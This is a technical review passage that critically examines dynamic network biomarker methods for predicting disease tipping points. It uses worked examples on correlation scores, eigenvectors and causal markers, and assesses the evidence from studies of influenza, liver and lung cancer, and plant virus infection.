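If two genes are uncorrelated in 16 reference samples, adding a patient who is one standard deviation above average on both raises their correlation from 0 to 0.06. Adding a patient who is three standard deviations above average on both raises it to 0.35 and gives a Z of 5.2, well above the 2.6 needed for significance at the 1 per cent level. If the patient deviates on only one of the genes, the correlation stays at zero.

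The change in correlation therefore depends only on the two deviations and the genes' existing correlation. A permanent shift in a patient's gene activity gets the same score as an equally large temporary fluctuation. Liu and colleagues contrast their method with ordinary biomarkers, which rely on changed levels, but the formula makes this contrast much weaker. Of the 25 genes common to all nine ill volunteers, 19 have known links to the body's response to viruses. These genes might belong to a system close to a threshold, or the immune system might have started to respond. An early immune response would still be a useful warning of symptoms, but we could explain it without the theory of critical transitions.

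The score also differs from the theory because it uses the absolute values of changes in correlation, which ignore whether a correlation rises or falls. Suppose two genes have a correlation of 0.9 in the reference set. Adding a patient who is three standard deviations above average on both raises the correlation to only 0.93, but adding one who is that far above average on one and equally far below on the other lowers it to 0.24. If the genes are in the same group, both changes raise the score, and the drop raises it far more, although the theory predicts stronger correlations within the group. The theory also predicts that correlations with genes outside the group fall, but any change in them, including a fall, lowers the score.

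### The landscape method

Clustering can give very different groups depending on its settings. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Detection for disease tipping points by landscape dynamic network biomarkers*, avoid it by giving each gene its own score. They first build the patient's network of significant links as before. The neighbourhood of a gene consists of the gene itself and all genes directly linked to it. Its score has three parts:

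- the average sED of the genes in the neighbourhood,
- the average absolute sPCC between the central gene and its neighbours,
- the average absolute sPCC between those neighbours and the genes one link further out.

The score is the product of the first two parts divided by the third. Ranking all genes by this score gives the landscape, and the average of the 20 highest scores is the patient's overall score. Liu and colleagues describe their choice of outsiders as heuristic, because some of a gene's neighbours may not belong to the dominant group.

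The landscape method is simpler to apply, and using the top 30 genes instead of the top 20 gave similar results in the influenza data. But it fixes the number of genes in advance, so the result cannot show how large the dominant group is. The top 20 genes also need not be linked to one another in the network. For the same volunteers, the earlier method found groups of hundreds of genes. A user who only wants a warning can accept this difference, but the two methods would give very different answers about which variables lead the transition.

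Both methods depend on the quality of the reference set. The 2018 paper warns that using fewer than ten reference samples may change the rankings considerably. In a small set, one unusual person can alter both the averages and the correlations used to assess every patient.

### What later variants replace

Later methods also add one patient to a reference set, but measure the effect differently. Some replace the composite index with an entropy, which measures how evenly a quantity is spread over several possibilities. *Identifying critical transitions and their leading biomolecular networks in complex diseases* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2012) introduced an entropy for local networks, and *Detecting tipping points of complex diseases by network information entropy* (Lyu, Chen and Liu, 2024) applies entropy to sample-specific networks.

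Hou and colleagues replace the Pearson correlation with the distance correlation, which measures whether samples that lie far apart on one gene also lie far apart on another. The distance correlation can therefore detect a U-shaped relation for which the Pearson correlation is zero. They then calculate each neighbour's share of a gene's total association, and use the Wasserstein distance to measure how much these shares shift when they add the new patient. This distance is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another, where effort is the amount moved multiplied by how far it moves. Suppose a gene has two neighbours with equal shares, and the new patient changes the shares to 70 and 30 per cent. If the neighbours' normal activity levels differ by 2 units, the distance is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4.

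If all of a gene's associations double, their shares stay the same and the score is zero. The score could therefore miss the general strengthening of correlations that the theory predicts within the dominant group. Hou and colleagues also begin with genes whose average activity differs more than fourfold between diseased and normal tissue. This excludes any gene that fluctuates more widely around an unchanged average, though such genes were the original reason to look beyond ordinary biomarkers.

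*sPGGM* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces pairwise correlations with a Gaussian graphical model, in which a link between two genes means that they remain related when all other genes are held constant. Two genes that correlate only because a third controls both have no link. The method fits one model to the reference samples and another after adding the patient's sample, using known protein interactions to limit the possible links. It then calculates the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. For the influenza data, Zhong and colleagues used each volunteer's first four samples as the reference. This removes lasting differences between people, but four samples are very few, and two of them were taken after infection.

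Bao and colleagues replace correlation with an enrichment test. They rank all genes by how much their activity has changed from a healthy baseline, then test whether a gene and its known interaction partners are concentrated at the top or bottom of the ranking. Each gene's score is the change in its activity multiplied by the change in enrichment. The method therefore finds networks of genes whose levels have changed together, which is closer to finding an ordinary biomarker than to testing the three DNB conditions. It also gave warnings for three of the eight influenza volunteers who stayed well. For tumours, Bao and colleagues average all patients at a stage and treat the result as a single sample, which removes most of the fluctuation among patients.

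### Do the methods agree?

Zhong and colleagues ran five single-sample methods on six cancers and two single-cell datasets, and the five methods did not all identify the same stage in any of the eight. Their own method and the landscape method agreed on three. They also used a simulated network of 18 variables, where the threshold and the seven leading variables are known, and report that their method gave the clearest signal under strong noise. Simulations like this are the fairest test available, but this result covers only one network and was reported by the developers of the winning method.

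Hou and colleagues compared their method with an entropy method and with one based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions. The entropy method picked the same stage as theirs in three of the five datasets, and the Kullback–Leibler method did so in two. They do not call this a full benchmark, because nobody has independently established which stages are critical.

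The papers also analyse some of the same cancers. The table gives the stage each method identified, where results are available. The landscape result for papillary kidney cancer comes from the comparison by Zhong and colleagues.

| Cancer | Single-sample DNB | Landscape DNB | Graphical model | Distance correlation | Local enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung adenocarcinoma | IIIB | IIB | – | IIIB | – |
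| Thyroid | III | III | II | – | – |
| Clear-cell kidney | – | II | II | III | – |
| Papillary kidney | – | III | III | II | – |
| Oesophagus | – | – | – | III | IB |
| Stomach | IIIB | – | – | – | II |

In every row, at least two methods disagree. Some of this disagreement may come from differences in data preparation. For lung cancer, the 2017 study used 58 reference samples and Hou and colleagues used 29. Individual methods give more stable results when only their settings change. Hou and colleagues found the same stages whether they used the top 15, 20 or 25 genes, but this stability is weak evidence that the stages are correct.

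Several papers support their choice of critical stage by showing that patients before it live longer than patients after it. Hou and colleagues point out that later cancer stages generally have a poorer prognosis, so almost any dividing line could produce such a difference. The 2018 landscape study offers somewhat better evidence for lung cancer. Survival did not differ significantly among the stages before IIB, nor among the stages after it, but it differed strongly between the two sets. That pattern fits an abrupt deterioration around stage IIB, although the single-sample and distance-correlation methods both place the critical stage at IIIB.

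## What the disease studies found

Diseases with a datable event, such as the first symptoms of influenza or the first spread of a tumour, provide a better test than cancer stages because researchers can check whether the signal comes before the event.

The strength of the evidence varies. Most studies search existing data, whose outcome the researchers already know, for a signal that preceded it. A result is more convincing if the same marker also works in an independent data set. An experiment showing that changing a gene changes the course of a disease does not show that the gene's fluctuations give a warning. The most convincing evidence would be a correct prediction for people whose outcome nobody yet knows.

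### Signals before a known event

The 2012 paper that introduced the method applied it to data from mice exposed to phosgene, a gas that injures the lungs. There were two to five samples per sampling period, and the signal appeared 8 hours after exposure. The paper's network diagram shows the group as 220 genes. The text gives a figure of 262, which includes both genes and transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on or off), so 220 is the better number for the group's size.

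With so few samples, the correlations contain even less information than in the diabetes study. Two points always lie on a straight line, so with two samples every correlation is 1 or −1, and the composite index reduces to the standard deviation. With three samples, the ratio of internal to outside correlation can hardly exceed 1.6.

Phosgene is also a sudden shock, while the theory describes a system whose conditions change slowly. The theory could still apply if the gas started damage that built up slowly compared with the time gene activity needs to recover from small disturbances. But gene activity can itself take hours to settle, so 8 hours is probably too short for the damage to build up much more slowly than that. Some mice may simply have deteriorated sooner than others. The samples at 8 hours would then mix mildly and severely injured animals, and such a mixture can meet all three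 DNB conditions without any slowing of recovery.

The influenza data are closer to what the theory requires, because the same 17 volunteers gave blood repeatedly. Using the single-sample method, Liu and colleagues got a correct warning at least 8 hours before symptoms for all nine volunteers who developed them, and one false alarm among the eight who stayed well. The volunteers gave blood every 7 to 9 hours for most of the study, so the shortest warning probably came from the last sample before symptoms began.

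Seventeen people are too few to measure accuracy well. With nine detections out of nine, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate extends down to 66 per cent, and with one false alarm out of eight, the interval for the false-alarm rate extends up to 53 per cent. These intervals also assume that the warning level was fixed before the data were seen, but Liu and colleagues chose it empirically. They report similar warnings when they lower the level from 2.0 to 1.6, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the exact level chosen.

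Liu and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the false alarm. The volunteer was the only one of the eight who wasn't white, and may have had a different threshold. Or the volunteer may have reached the critical state and recovered. We can't learn much about different thresholds from one person. An unnoticed recovery is a more troublesome explanation because it could excuse any false alarm. To use it fairly, researchers would have to state beforehand how they will recognise such a recovery.

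The tests of the landscape, graphical-model and local-enrichment methods used the same volunteers, so their successes don't count as independent confirmations.

### Samples that fall between two states

Liver cancer often spreads to the lungs. In *Dynamic network biomarker indicates pulmonary metastasis at the tipping point* (2018), Yang, Li and colleagues studied this in mice with pieces of a human liver tumour implanted in their livers, examining five animals in each of weeks 2, 3, 4 and 5. All the tumours came from one cell line that spreads readily, so these mice are closer to copies of a single system than patients are. The composite index gave a strong signal for a group of 334 genes in week 3, but tumours in the lungs were visible only in week 5.

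Their version of the index multiplies the usual formula by the square root of the number of genes in the group. A group of 334 genes therefore scores about four times as high as a group of 20 with the same standard deviation and correlations. This favours large groups when an analyst chooses between candidates, but makes no difference when the analyst follows one group over time.

Yang and colleagues searched the blood of the mice for tumour cells to find out when the spread began. According to the main text, the cells appeared only in weeks 4 and 5, after the signal, but a figure caption gives week 3. If the caption is correct, the signal coincided with the start of the spread and gave no advance warning.

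The signal may also have a cause other than a critical state. Yang and colleagues clustered the tumours by gene activity and obtained one mostly early and one mostly late cluster. Two of the five tumours from week 3 fell into the early cluster and three into the late one. The team interprets this scatter as a sign of the critical state, but a mixture of early and late tumours would look the same. The false signal from such a mixture would be close to its strongest here, because the tumours are split almost evenly between the clusters.

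Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Low-Grade Dysplastic Nodules Revealed as the Tipping Point during Multistep Hepatocarcinogenesis*, analysed 48 liver tissue samples from patients with hepatitis C. The samples covered five stages, with 7 to 13 samples per stage: normal liver, cirrhosis (scarring), low-grade nodules, high-grade nodules and very early cancer. The index was highest for the ten low-grade nodules, where the analysis identified a group of 59 genes. When the samples were grouped by gene activity, these nodules were scattered among the cirrhosis samples and the high-grade nodules rather than forming their own cluster.

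If the low-grade nodules were simply a mixture, with some resembling cirrhosis and others resembling high-grade nodules, the genes that distinguish cirrhosis from high-grade nodules should vary most among the low-grade nodules and make up much of the group. Lu and colleagues found 1,208 such genes, but they included only two of the group's 59 genes. If the data cover about 20,000 genes, a random selection of 59 would include three or four. The signal therefore seems to reflect something other than such a mixture.

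The ten samples could also mix patients who had a strong response to viruses with patients who had a weak one. The group is rich in genes that respond to viruses, and these genes would then vary together across the samples even if no liver was near a threshold. The samples may not all be independent, because the full collection contains 75 tissue samples from only 48 patients.

### Categories in place of time

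Lu and colleagues did not follow individual nodules to see which became cancerous, and the studies of tumour stages have the same limitation. Reviewers of a related method touched on this problem. *Identifying the critical state of cancers by single-sample Markov flow entropy* tests the method on four types of tumour from The Cancer Genome Atlas. In PeerJ's *Review History* for the paper, one reviewer describes part of the analysis as "retrospective comparisons of patients in various disease states". The other, commenting on dynamic processes, doubts that the Atlas has any information on stages, though it does record the stage of many tumours. Both reviewers accepted the revised paper.

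Samples taken from different patients at different stages are not a time course, an objection neither reviewer spells out in full. Surgeons remove many lung tumours at stage I, and some of those patients never reach stage III. Patients diagnosed at stage III are more likely to have fast-growing tumours or to have seen a doctor late. Any difference between the stages can therefore come from which patients are in them, without any change in how a single tumour behaves.

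The lung cancer data that Liu and colleagues used in 2017 contain 230 patients at stage I but only 10 at stage IIIB, which had the highest average score. If individual scores vary equally at all stages, the standard error of the average is about 3.5 times as large for those 10 patients as for the 124 at stage IB. The stage with the fewest patients is therefore the most likely to have an extreme average by chance.

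In *Identifying Early Warning Signals for the Sudden Transition*, Tarazona, Forment and Elena (2019) reanalysed gene activity in tobacco plants infected with seven variants of tobacco etch virus. The mildest variant causes scattered pale spots, and the most severe, the natural form of the virus, causes dead tissue and stunted growth. They treat the variants as seven categories of one disease, numbered I to VII, and use these categories in place of time. This substitute is even further from time, because a plant with a mild variant does not pass through the others as it gets sicker.

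Tarazona and colleagues first selected genes whose average activity changed systematically across the categories. Like the filter in the distance-correlation method, this excludes genes whose activity fluctuates more but whose average stays the same. About 500 genes changed suddenly between the mildest categories, compared with 2,616 between categories IV and V. They then mapped the selected genes onto known networks of a related plant, *Arabidopsis*, and calculated the composite index for each connected group.

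In a network of protein interactions, 45 groups of genes exceeded the cut-off; 27 of them contained only two genes, and the largest contained nine. In a network of gene regulation, three groups exceeded it, with 3, 8 and 40 genes. Category IV had the most peaks in the protein network. The groups of 3 and 8 genes also peaked there, while the group of 40 peaked in category VI. Tarazona and colleagues conclude from these peaks that the transition to severe disease lies near category IV.

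The small groups are a weakness, because Tarazona and colleagues divide each group's index by its lowest value in any category. In a group of two genes, the internal correlation is a single number, which can be close to zero by chance. If this happens in one category, the lowest value of the index is also close to zero, and dividing by it makes the index look very high in the other categories.

The order of the categories is also doubtful. It combines symptoms with how well each virus multiplies and how strongly it changes gene activity. Symptoms alone would give a different order, since the variant in category V causes only mild etching of the leaves, while the one in category IV causes intense etching and dwarfism. The peak in category IV would then come from plants that are already severely ill, so it would not be an early warning.

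The categories also differ in which viral protein is mutated. The variants in categories I to III have mutations in one protein, the variant in category IV in a second, and those in V and VI in a third. The jump in gene activity between categories IV and V could therefore depend on which protein is altered and have little to do with a disease passing a threshold.

### Testing the genes instead of the signal

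Yang and colleagues followed up their result more than most, testing one of the 334 genes in their group, CALML3, in cells, mice and patients. To choose it, they ranked the genes by how many links each had to genes whose average activity changed, how many relevant pathways it belonged to, and whether and how its own average activity changed. The three DNB conditions affected this choice only by determining which genes were in the group.

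When Yang and colleagues increased CALML3 in a cell line that spreads readily, the cells multiplied, moved and invaded less. Mice with these cells developed smaller tumours and fewer growths in the lungs. When they removed the gene from a related line that started with more CALML3, the cells multiplied, moved and invaded more.

CALML3 therefore restrains this cancer, at least in these cells. Part of its effect on spread may be due to slower growth, since the original tumours were also smaller. The experiments don't show that a DNB search is a good way to find such genes, because Yang and colleagues did not test genes from outside the group that ranked equally high on the other criteria. They also don't show whether week 3 is a turning point. Testing that would require changing the gene's activity before and after that week and comparing the results.

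Yang and colleagues studied stored tumour samples from patients who had surgery between 2009 and 2011. From 3,544 patients, they selected 100 with lung metastases and 170 without. CALML3 was low in the tumours of 86 of the 100 patients with metastases and 70 of the 170 without. Five years after surgery, 8 per cent of patients whose tumours tested negative for CALML3 were alive, compared with 60 per cent of those whose tumours tested positive.

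Yang and colleagues selected patients by outcome, so these numbers would be less impressive in an ordinary group of patients. In their sample, 37 per cent of patients had lung metastases, compared with 55 per cent of those with low CALML3. Suppose only 10 per cent of all surgical patients develop lung metastases. If the share of patients with low CALML3 in each group, with and without metastases, matched the study, only 19 per cent of patients with low CALML3 would develop them. The study's survival rates also do not represent typical patients, because people with metastases are overrepresented.

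The patient study also tested an ordinary biomarker, the level of a single protein, CALML3, in one sample. CALML3 was somewhat better than two other markers, VEGF and vimentin, at distinguishing patients whose cancer returned from those whose cancer did not. It scored 0.72, against 0.64 for VEGF and 0.67 for vimentin, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This result is useful for liver cancer, but it is not evidence about whether growing fluctuations or correlations warn of metastasis.

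Lu and colleagues also divided 122 liver cancer patients from an independent data set into two groups by the activity of the 59 genes, and survival differed clearly between the groups. A division based on randomly chosen genes outside the DNB did not predict survival. Individually, 14 of the 59 genes predicted survival at the 5 per cent significance level, compared with about three expected by chance. The genes therefore contain information about prognosis. But all 122 patients already had cancer, so their survival cannot show whether the genes warn that a nodule is about to become cancerous.

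### Intervening before and after the transition

A lung cancer experiment in mice supports the idea of a reversible pre-disease state. In *Oxidative stress-triggered Wnt signaling perturbation characterizes the tipping point*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2023) studied tumours caused by a mutation in the gene *Kras* and the loss of the gene *Lkb1*.

The tumours are adenocarcinomas 6 weeks after researchers activate the genetic changes, and squamous carcinomas begin to appear at 8 weeks. Fang and colleagues measured gene activity in normal lungs and in tumours at weeks 4, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The composite index peaked sharply at week 7. The group was enriched for genes in the Wnt signalling pathway, whose activity dropped suddenly after that week.

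They then used genetic changes to switch the Wnt pathway off or keep it permanently on. At week 8, all 12 mice with the pathway switched off had squamous tumours, compared with 4 of the 24 mice without this change. In a second experiment, with 12 mice per group, permanent activation made squamous tumours significantly rarer at week 10. Wnt signalling clearly affects whether the tumours change type, but the genetic changes took effect when the tumours were initiated, so the experiments can't show whether timing matters.

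In this mouse model, drugs that activate the Wnt pathway inhibited the change to squamous carcinoma when given before the transition, but not after it. This is stronger evidence that timing matters than a correlation in existing data would be, because the researchers controlled when treatment began.

A limited period in which treatment works doesn't by itself prove that the tumours crossed the kind of threshold the theory describes. Wnt signalling may matter only while a cell is changing type. To demonstrate hysteresis, researchers would have to vary the strength of the treatment as well as its timing. They could test whether strongly activating Wnt can still reverse the change when returning it to its earlier level is no longer enough.

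Fang and colleagues also investigated why Wnt activity falls. Reactive oxygen species, which damage cells, accumulated in the tumours and peaked at week 7. Chemicals that raised their level in cultured tumour cells suppressed the Wnt pathway, and removing the gene *FoxO3a* weakened this effect. This suggests that oxidative stress could be the changing condition that pushes the tumours toward the transition. The squamous state persists after the stress has peaked, as hysteresis would predict. However, the stress might fall because squamous tumours produce fewer reactive oxygen species.

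The experiment is much weaker evidence for the DNB index. Week 7 was the last sampled week before squamous tumours appeared, so a pathologist with a microscope could have chosen the same dividing line. An ordinary comparison of average gene activity before and after week 7 also pointed to the Wnt pathway. The drug treatment would therefore have had the same effect even if nobody had calculated the index.

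The peak could partly come from a mixture of tumours at different stages. Adenocarcinomas varied more at week 7 than at week 6, including in the activity of genes that mark this tumour type. This could be because all the tumours were less stable, or because some had begun to change and others had not. Fang and colleagues confirmed the peak with a sliding window that artificially increases the number of samples at each time point. If the window combines samples from neighbouring weeks, it can also create a mixture, so it isn't an independent check.

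A direct test of the index must separate it from the age of the tumour. Researchers could take small tissue samples from mice with tumours of the same age, calculate a score for each mouse, and give them all the same drug. If the index measures how close a tumour is to the transition, the drug should work better in mice whose scores have not yet peaked than in those that have passed the peak. If all the mice respond alike, the index predicts their response no better than tumour age does.

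The evidence for this transition is less direct in humans. *Counteracting lineage-specific transcription factor network finely tunes lung adeno-to-squamous transdifferentiation* covers 109 lung cancer specimens that contain both tissue types. A DNB analysis identified an inflammatory subtype as the critical stage. The subtypes come from clustering the specimens by gene activity, so their order in time is inferred, and the drug experiment in mice does not confirm that order.

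### The state of clinical validation

In all of these studies, researchers calculated the index from data for which they already knew the outcome or the order of stages. When they added an experiment or an independent data set, they used it to test particular genes or a pathway.

| Study | Where the signal appeared | Experiment or independent data |
|---|---|---|
| Phosgene in mice, 2012 | 8 hours after exposure | – |
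| Influenza, Liu and colleagues | At least 8 hours before symptoms | – |
| Liver cancer spreading to the lungs, Yang and colleagues | Week 3 | Effects of one gene in cells and mice, and its protein level in 270 patients |
| Onset of liver cancer, Lu and colleagues | Low-grade nodules | Activity of the 59 genes in 122 patients who already had cancer |
| Tobacco etch disease, Tarazona and colleagues | Mostly category IV | – |
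| Change of lung tumour type, Fang and colleagues | Week 7 | Effect of Wnt signalling, and the timing of drug treatment |

A limited search of papers listed in PubMed from June 2024 to October 2026 found no prospective clinical test, meaning one that uses a DNB to make predictions about patients before their outcomes are known. The search did not cover trial registries, so a trial without published results could exist.

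The March 2026 overview by Chen and colleagues does not mention such a test either. They write that the field still lacks systematic models for predicting what an intervention will do near a critical transition. For heart attacks and strokes, they suggest continuous sensors to capture early changes. *Toward A Pre-disease State-centered New Paradigm in Multi-omics Research* lists two further problems: extracting time-resolved DNBs from data with very many variables, and distinguishing biological signals from noise.

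According to Chen and colleagues, China's National Natural Science Foundation has funded projects on measuring the pre-disease state since 2022, and a publicly funded Japanese research programme on very early disease prediction and intervention began in 2019.

Influenza would be a practical disease for a first prospective test, because researchers in a challenge study choose the moment of infection and any symptoms usually appear within days. They could publish the reference set, the warning level and the rules for selecting genes beforehand, then score new volunteers before anyone falls ill. If the method gave a warning for all of 40 volunteers who later developed symptoms, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its detection rate would start at 91 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the nine symptomatic volunteers in the existing data. Researchers could also use the same blood samples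 to test whether the average activity of a few antiviral genes gives an equally early warning.

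## What it means for a group to lead

Papers on the DNB method often call the dominant group the leading network of a transition. "Leading" can mean that the group shows the warning most clearly, that it changes state before the rest of the system, or that it causes the change. A test for approaching illness requires only the first to be true, but a drug aimed at the group will prevent the illness only if the group helps cause it.

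Chen and colleagues made the first two claims in 2012 and explicitly declined to make the third. Some later papers go further. Liu and colleagues wrote in their 2013 review that leading networks "drive the whole system to initiate such transitions", and Vafaee describes a DNB as a network that can drive the system into the disease state. Another review, *Pathway mapping and development of disease-specific biomarkers*, states that the DNB has been proven to initiate the transition. But the three conditions show only which variables the slow mode is visible in, and even in a system of two variables, the one that shows it most need not be a cause of the transition.

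### A follower that fluctuates more than its leader

Let x and y be the deviations of two variables from their balance levels. At each step, x keeps 0.99 of its own deviation. The other variable, y, keeps half of its own deviation and adds the whole of x's:

x(t+1) = 0.99 x(t) + shock,

y(t+1) = x(t) + 0.5 y(t) + shock.

The eigenvalues are 0.99 and 0.5. In the slow mode, both variables shrink to 0.99 of their size at each step. If x is 1, then y must satisfy 0.99y = 1 + 0.5y, so the loadings are 1 for x and 2.04 for y.

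With independent shocks of variance 1, the standard deviation is 7.1 for x and 14.1 for y, and their correlation is 0.98. Both variables belong to the dominant group, and y gives the stronger signal, but only x is losing stability. Raising x by one unit excites the slow mode, so after ten steps x is still at 0.90 and y has risen to 1.84. Raising y by one unit does not excite the slow mode, so x does not change and less than a thousandth of the disturbance remains after ten steps.

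A treatment aimed at y could look successful without making the system any safer. Suppose it made y keep none of its own deviation instead of half. The standard deviation of y would fall from 14.1 to 7.2, but the dominant eigenvalue would still be 0.99.

### Right and left eigenvectors

Mathematicians call the list of loadings the right eigenvector. It describes where the slow mode is visible. The left eigenvector describes where the mode can be pushed, by giving the amount that a one-unit push on each variable adds to the slow mode. If A is the table of weights, with aᵢⱼ the influence of variable j on variable i, the right eigenvector v and the left eigenvector w satisfy

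Av = λ₁v and wᵀA = λ₁wᵀ.

In the example, the right eigenvector is (1, 2.04) and the left eigenvector is (1, 0).

In the reverse case, x keeps 0.5 of its deviation and y keeps 0.99, while x still influences y with weight 1. Only y carries the slow mode, because x recovers quickly and is not influenced by y. But a push on x adds twice as much to the slow mode as an equal push on y, because y accumulates the effect of x over several steps.

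| | x losing stability | y losing stability |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of x | 7.1 | 1.2 |
| Standard deviation of y | 14.1 | 15.8 |
| Correlation of x and y | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Right eigenvector (x, y) | (1, 2.04) | (0, 1) |
| Left eigenvector (x, y) | (1, 0) | (2.04, 1) |

An analyst who measured only y could hardly tell the two cases apart, because in both y fluctuates widely and has a lag-1 autocorrelation above 0.99. Measuring x as well shows which variable is losing stability. In the reversed case, the three DNB conditions correctly leave x out of the group, yet shocks to x produce about 80 per cent of y's variance, so shielding x from shocks might be a better way to calm the system.

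The two eigenvectors also determine which influences matter for the system's distance from the threshold. If we scale them so that the sum of the products wᵢvᵢ is 1, a small change in the influence of variable j on variable i changes the dominant eigenvalue by approximately

Δλ₁ = wᵢ vⱼ Δaᵢⱼ.

In the original example, changes to y's own recovery or to the influence of x on y have no effect on the largest eigenvalue, because the left eigenvector is zero at y. But adding an influence of y on x with a weight of only 0.005 would raise the eigenvalue from 0.99 to 1. *Characterizing the dynamical importance of network nodes and links* uses both eigenvectors in a similar way to rank the parts of a network by how much removing them would change its largest eigenvalue. By this standard, y has no importance in the original example, since removing it leaves the eigenvalue at 0.99, while removing x lowers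 it to 0.5.

The two eigenvectors differ because influence between variables is one-way or unequal. If the variables in every pair influence each other equally, the eigenvectors are the same, and the most visible variable is also the most effective one to push. Genes rarely influence each other equally. In the five-gene network, for example, pushing gene 3 excites the slow mode even though gene 3 has a loading of zero.

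A node's number of links is not a reliable substitute for this calculation. In *Origins of Instability in Dynamical Systems on Undirected Networks*, Dawn, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found that when links have no direction, instability can start in nodes with unusually few links, in nodes with unusually many, or everywhere at once, depending on the details of the model.

An important variable can also be hard to see. According to *Dynamics of a producer-parasite ecosystem on the brink of collapse* (2013), a species may have only a small loading, so watching it alone reveals little about the stability of its ecosystem. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) reports that in systems with many variables, the usual signals may appear only very close to the threshold, even though the tipping mechanism is unchanged.

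### Which variables change first

The theory supports the claim that the group changes before the rest of the system, but it gives no order of change within the group. Just past the threshold, the system leaves its old state along the slow mode, so variables with non-zero loadings on that mode start to move while the others at first stay where they are.

Suppose the deviation of x in the original example is multiplied by 1.01 at each step, which puts the system just past its threshold. The deviations of both variables then grow by 1 per cent per step, with y's about 1.96 times x's. If we count a variable as changed once its deviation reaches 10, y changes about 68 steps before x, even though y grows only because x does. If we measured y in units three times as large, x would appear to change first. The observed order of change is therefore weak evidence about which variable is responsible.

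Large networks may also tip in stages. *Early Warnings for Multistage Transitions in Dynamics on Networks* (2022) points out that the parts of a network can behave differently and give different warnings. The first part to tip does not necessarily set off the later stages.

The original cause may not be among the fluctuating variables. In a lake, rising phosphorus input makes the clear state less stable, but the input itself can increase smoothly. It would then meet none of the DNB conditions, even though reducing it is the obvious remedy.

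### Causal network markers

Correlations are the same in both directions, so they cannot show which of two variables influences the other. Bian and colleagues therefore replace them with measures of directed influence. One is Granger causality, which asks whether knowing variable j improves the prediction of variable i. The analyst first predicts the next value of i from its present value alone, then adds the present value of j, and compares the two prediction errors:

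GC(j → i) = ln(error variance without j / error variance with j).

In the original two-variable example, adding x reduces the error variance for y from 2.65 to 1, which gives a Granger causality of 0.98. Adding y does not improve the prediction of x. Granger causality recovers the correct direction, provided that x and y are the whole system.

Transfer entropy, the second measure, quantifies how much knowing j reduces uncertainty about the next value of i. It can also detect non-linear influences. If all values are normally distributed, it contains the same information as Granger causality.

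Bian and colleagues prove that Granger causality from a member of the dominant group to an outsider with zero loading goes to zero at the threshold, while causality in the other directions stays bounded. Their causal network marker is the inverse of the average causality from members to outsiders, so it should rise steeply as the system approaches the threshold.

The members keep influencing the outsiders even as the measured causality vanishes. In the five-gene network, genes 1 and 2 repress gene 5 just as strongly at the threshold as far from it. But their effects cancel in the slow mode, so near the threshold gene 1 alone is almost no help in predicting the next value of gene 5. The marker measures this loss of predictive value.

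The marker also works poorly for the simplest kind of modular system. In the reversed two-variable example, y is the group and has no influence on x, so the causality from the group to the outsider is zero and the marker is infinite at every distance from the threshold. With real data the marker would be large and noisy, but would not rise systematically as y lost stability. If the outsider instead has a small loading, the theorem no longer guarantees that the causality vanishes, so the marker may level off.

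Bian and colleagues simulated a network of pollinators, and the marker rose as they gradually strengthened the pollinators' mutual support, as it had for the five genes. They also simulated predators and prey on a grid of 121 squares, where an even distribution breaks up into a pattern when a parameter reaches about 2. In that simulation, the markers rose rapidly only when the pattern appeared, so they detected the transition but gave little warning of it.

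The test on real data used recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of people with epilepsy. Each recording ran from three minutes before a seizure to three minutes after it. The results are the percentages of seizures in which a marker gave a valid signal.

| Marker | Seizures with a valid signal |
|---|---|
| Granger causality alone | 68% |
| Transfer entropy alone | 74% |
| Composite index of the DNB method | 79% |
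| At least one of the two causal markers | 92% |
| All three markers | 43% |

Bian and colleagues conclude that causal markers are more accurate than the DNB, but they compare the combined result of two markers with the result of a single composite index. Each causal marker on its own did worse than the composite index. Two independent tests with success rates of 68 and 74 per cent would together catch 92 per cent of seizures, which is the reported figure. A fairer comparison would pair the composite index with a second test.

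The percentages are also weak evidence of how well the markers would predict seizures. Bian and colleagues chose the dominant group by the variance of each electrode's signal during the onset period, which a doctor could not know before the seizure. Every recording contained a seizure, so the test could not measure how often the markers rise when no seizure follows.

### Arrows without a time order

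Granger causality needs a series of measurements over time, but most gene studies only have data from separate patients. Two recent methods still infer directed links between genes from such data.

Peng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) propose directed network flow entropy in *DNFE*. The method starts from a network of correlated genes and gives each link a direction using a label that marks each sample as a control or a case. It draws an arrow from gene A to gene B if the average of the two genes contains more information about the label than gene A alone. It then adds a sample to the reference set and calculates an entropy from the changes in correlation around each gene.

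An arrow shows which of two genes is more informative about the illness, not whether one regulates the other. Suppose a third gene controls both A and B, so that they have a correlation of 0.5 among healthy people and among patients, and the illness raises B by two standard deviations but leaves A unchanged. The average of A and B separates patients from healthy people by 1.15 standard deviations, which is better than A alone and worse than B alone, so the method draws an arrow from A to B. A change in the more informative gene could just as well be a consequence of the illness as a cause.

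Peng and colleagues report that their score rises sharply at the threshold in simulated networks of 11, 100 and 1,000 genes, and that noise affects it less than four other methods in the smallest network. They used the score to identify 12 and 36 hours as critical times in human stem cells turning into another cell type. In papillary kidney cancer, they identified stage II as critical, whereas earlier methods had given either stage II or stage III.

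These tests assess the timing of a transition but not whether the arrows are correct. Even the evidence on timing is weaker than it looks, because Peng and colleagues adjusted how much incoming arrows count relative to outgoing ones while checking the results against clinical observations. They set this constant to one fifth. They write that experimental confirmation is still needed, although the paper's opening refers to identifying the "driving network" of a tipping point.

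Tong, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *BCTI*, use a Bayesian network, a diagram of arrows in which each gene depends on the genes that point to it. The method first keeps gene pairs whose correlation is at least about 0.43 in absolute value. It then adds, removes and reverses arrows to minimise a score, which is the sum of all genes' squared prediction errors plus a penalty for each arrow. The lowest score at each stage is also the warning signal, because it rises when the genes fluctuate more.

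For two genes whose values are centred on their averages, an arrow from X to Y leaves all of X's variance unexplained and explains a share ρ² of Y's, where ρ is their correlation. The score is therefore lower when the arrow points from the less variable gene to the more variable one. In the original two-variable example, the variances of x and y are 50 and 200, so the arrow correctly points from x to y. Measuring y in units ten times as large would reduce its variance to 2 and reverse the arrow. If we scaled both variables to the same variance, the two directions would fit equally well.

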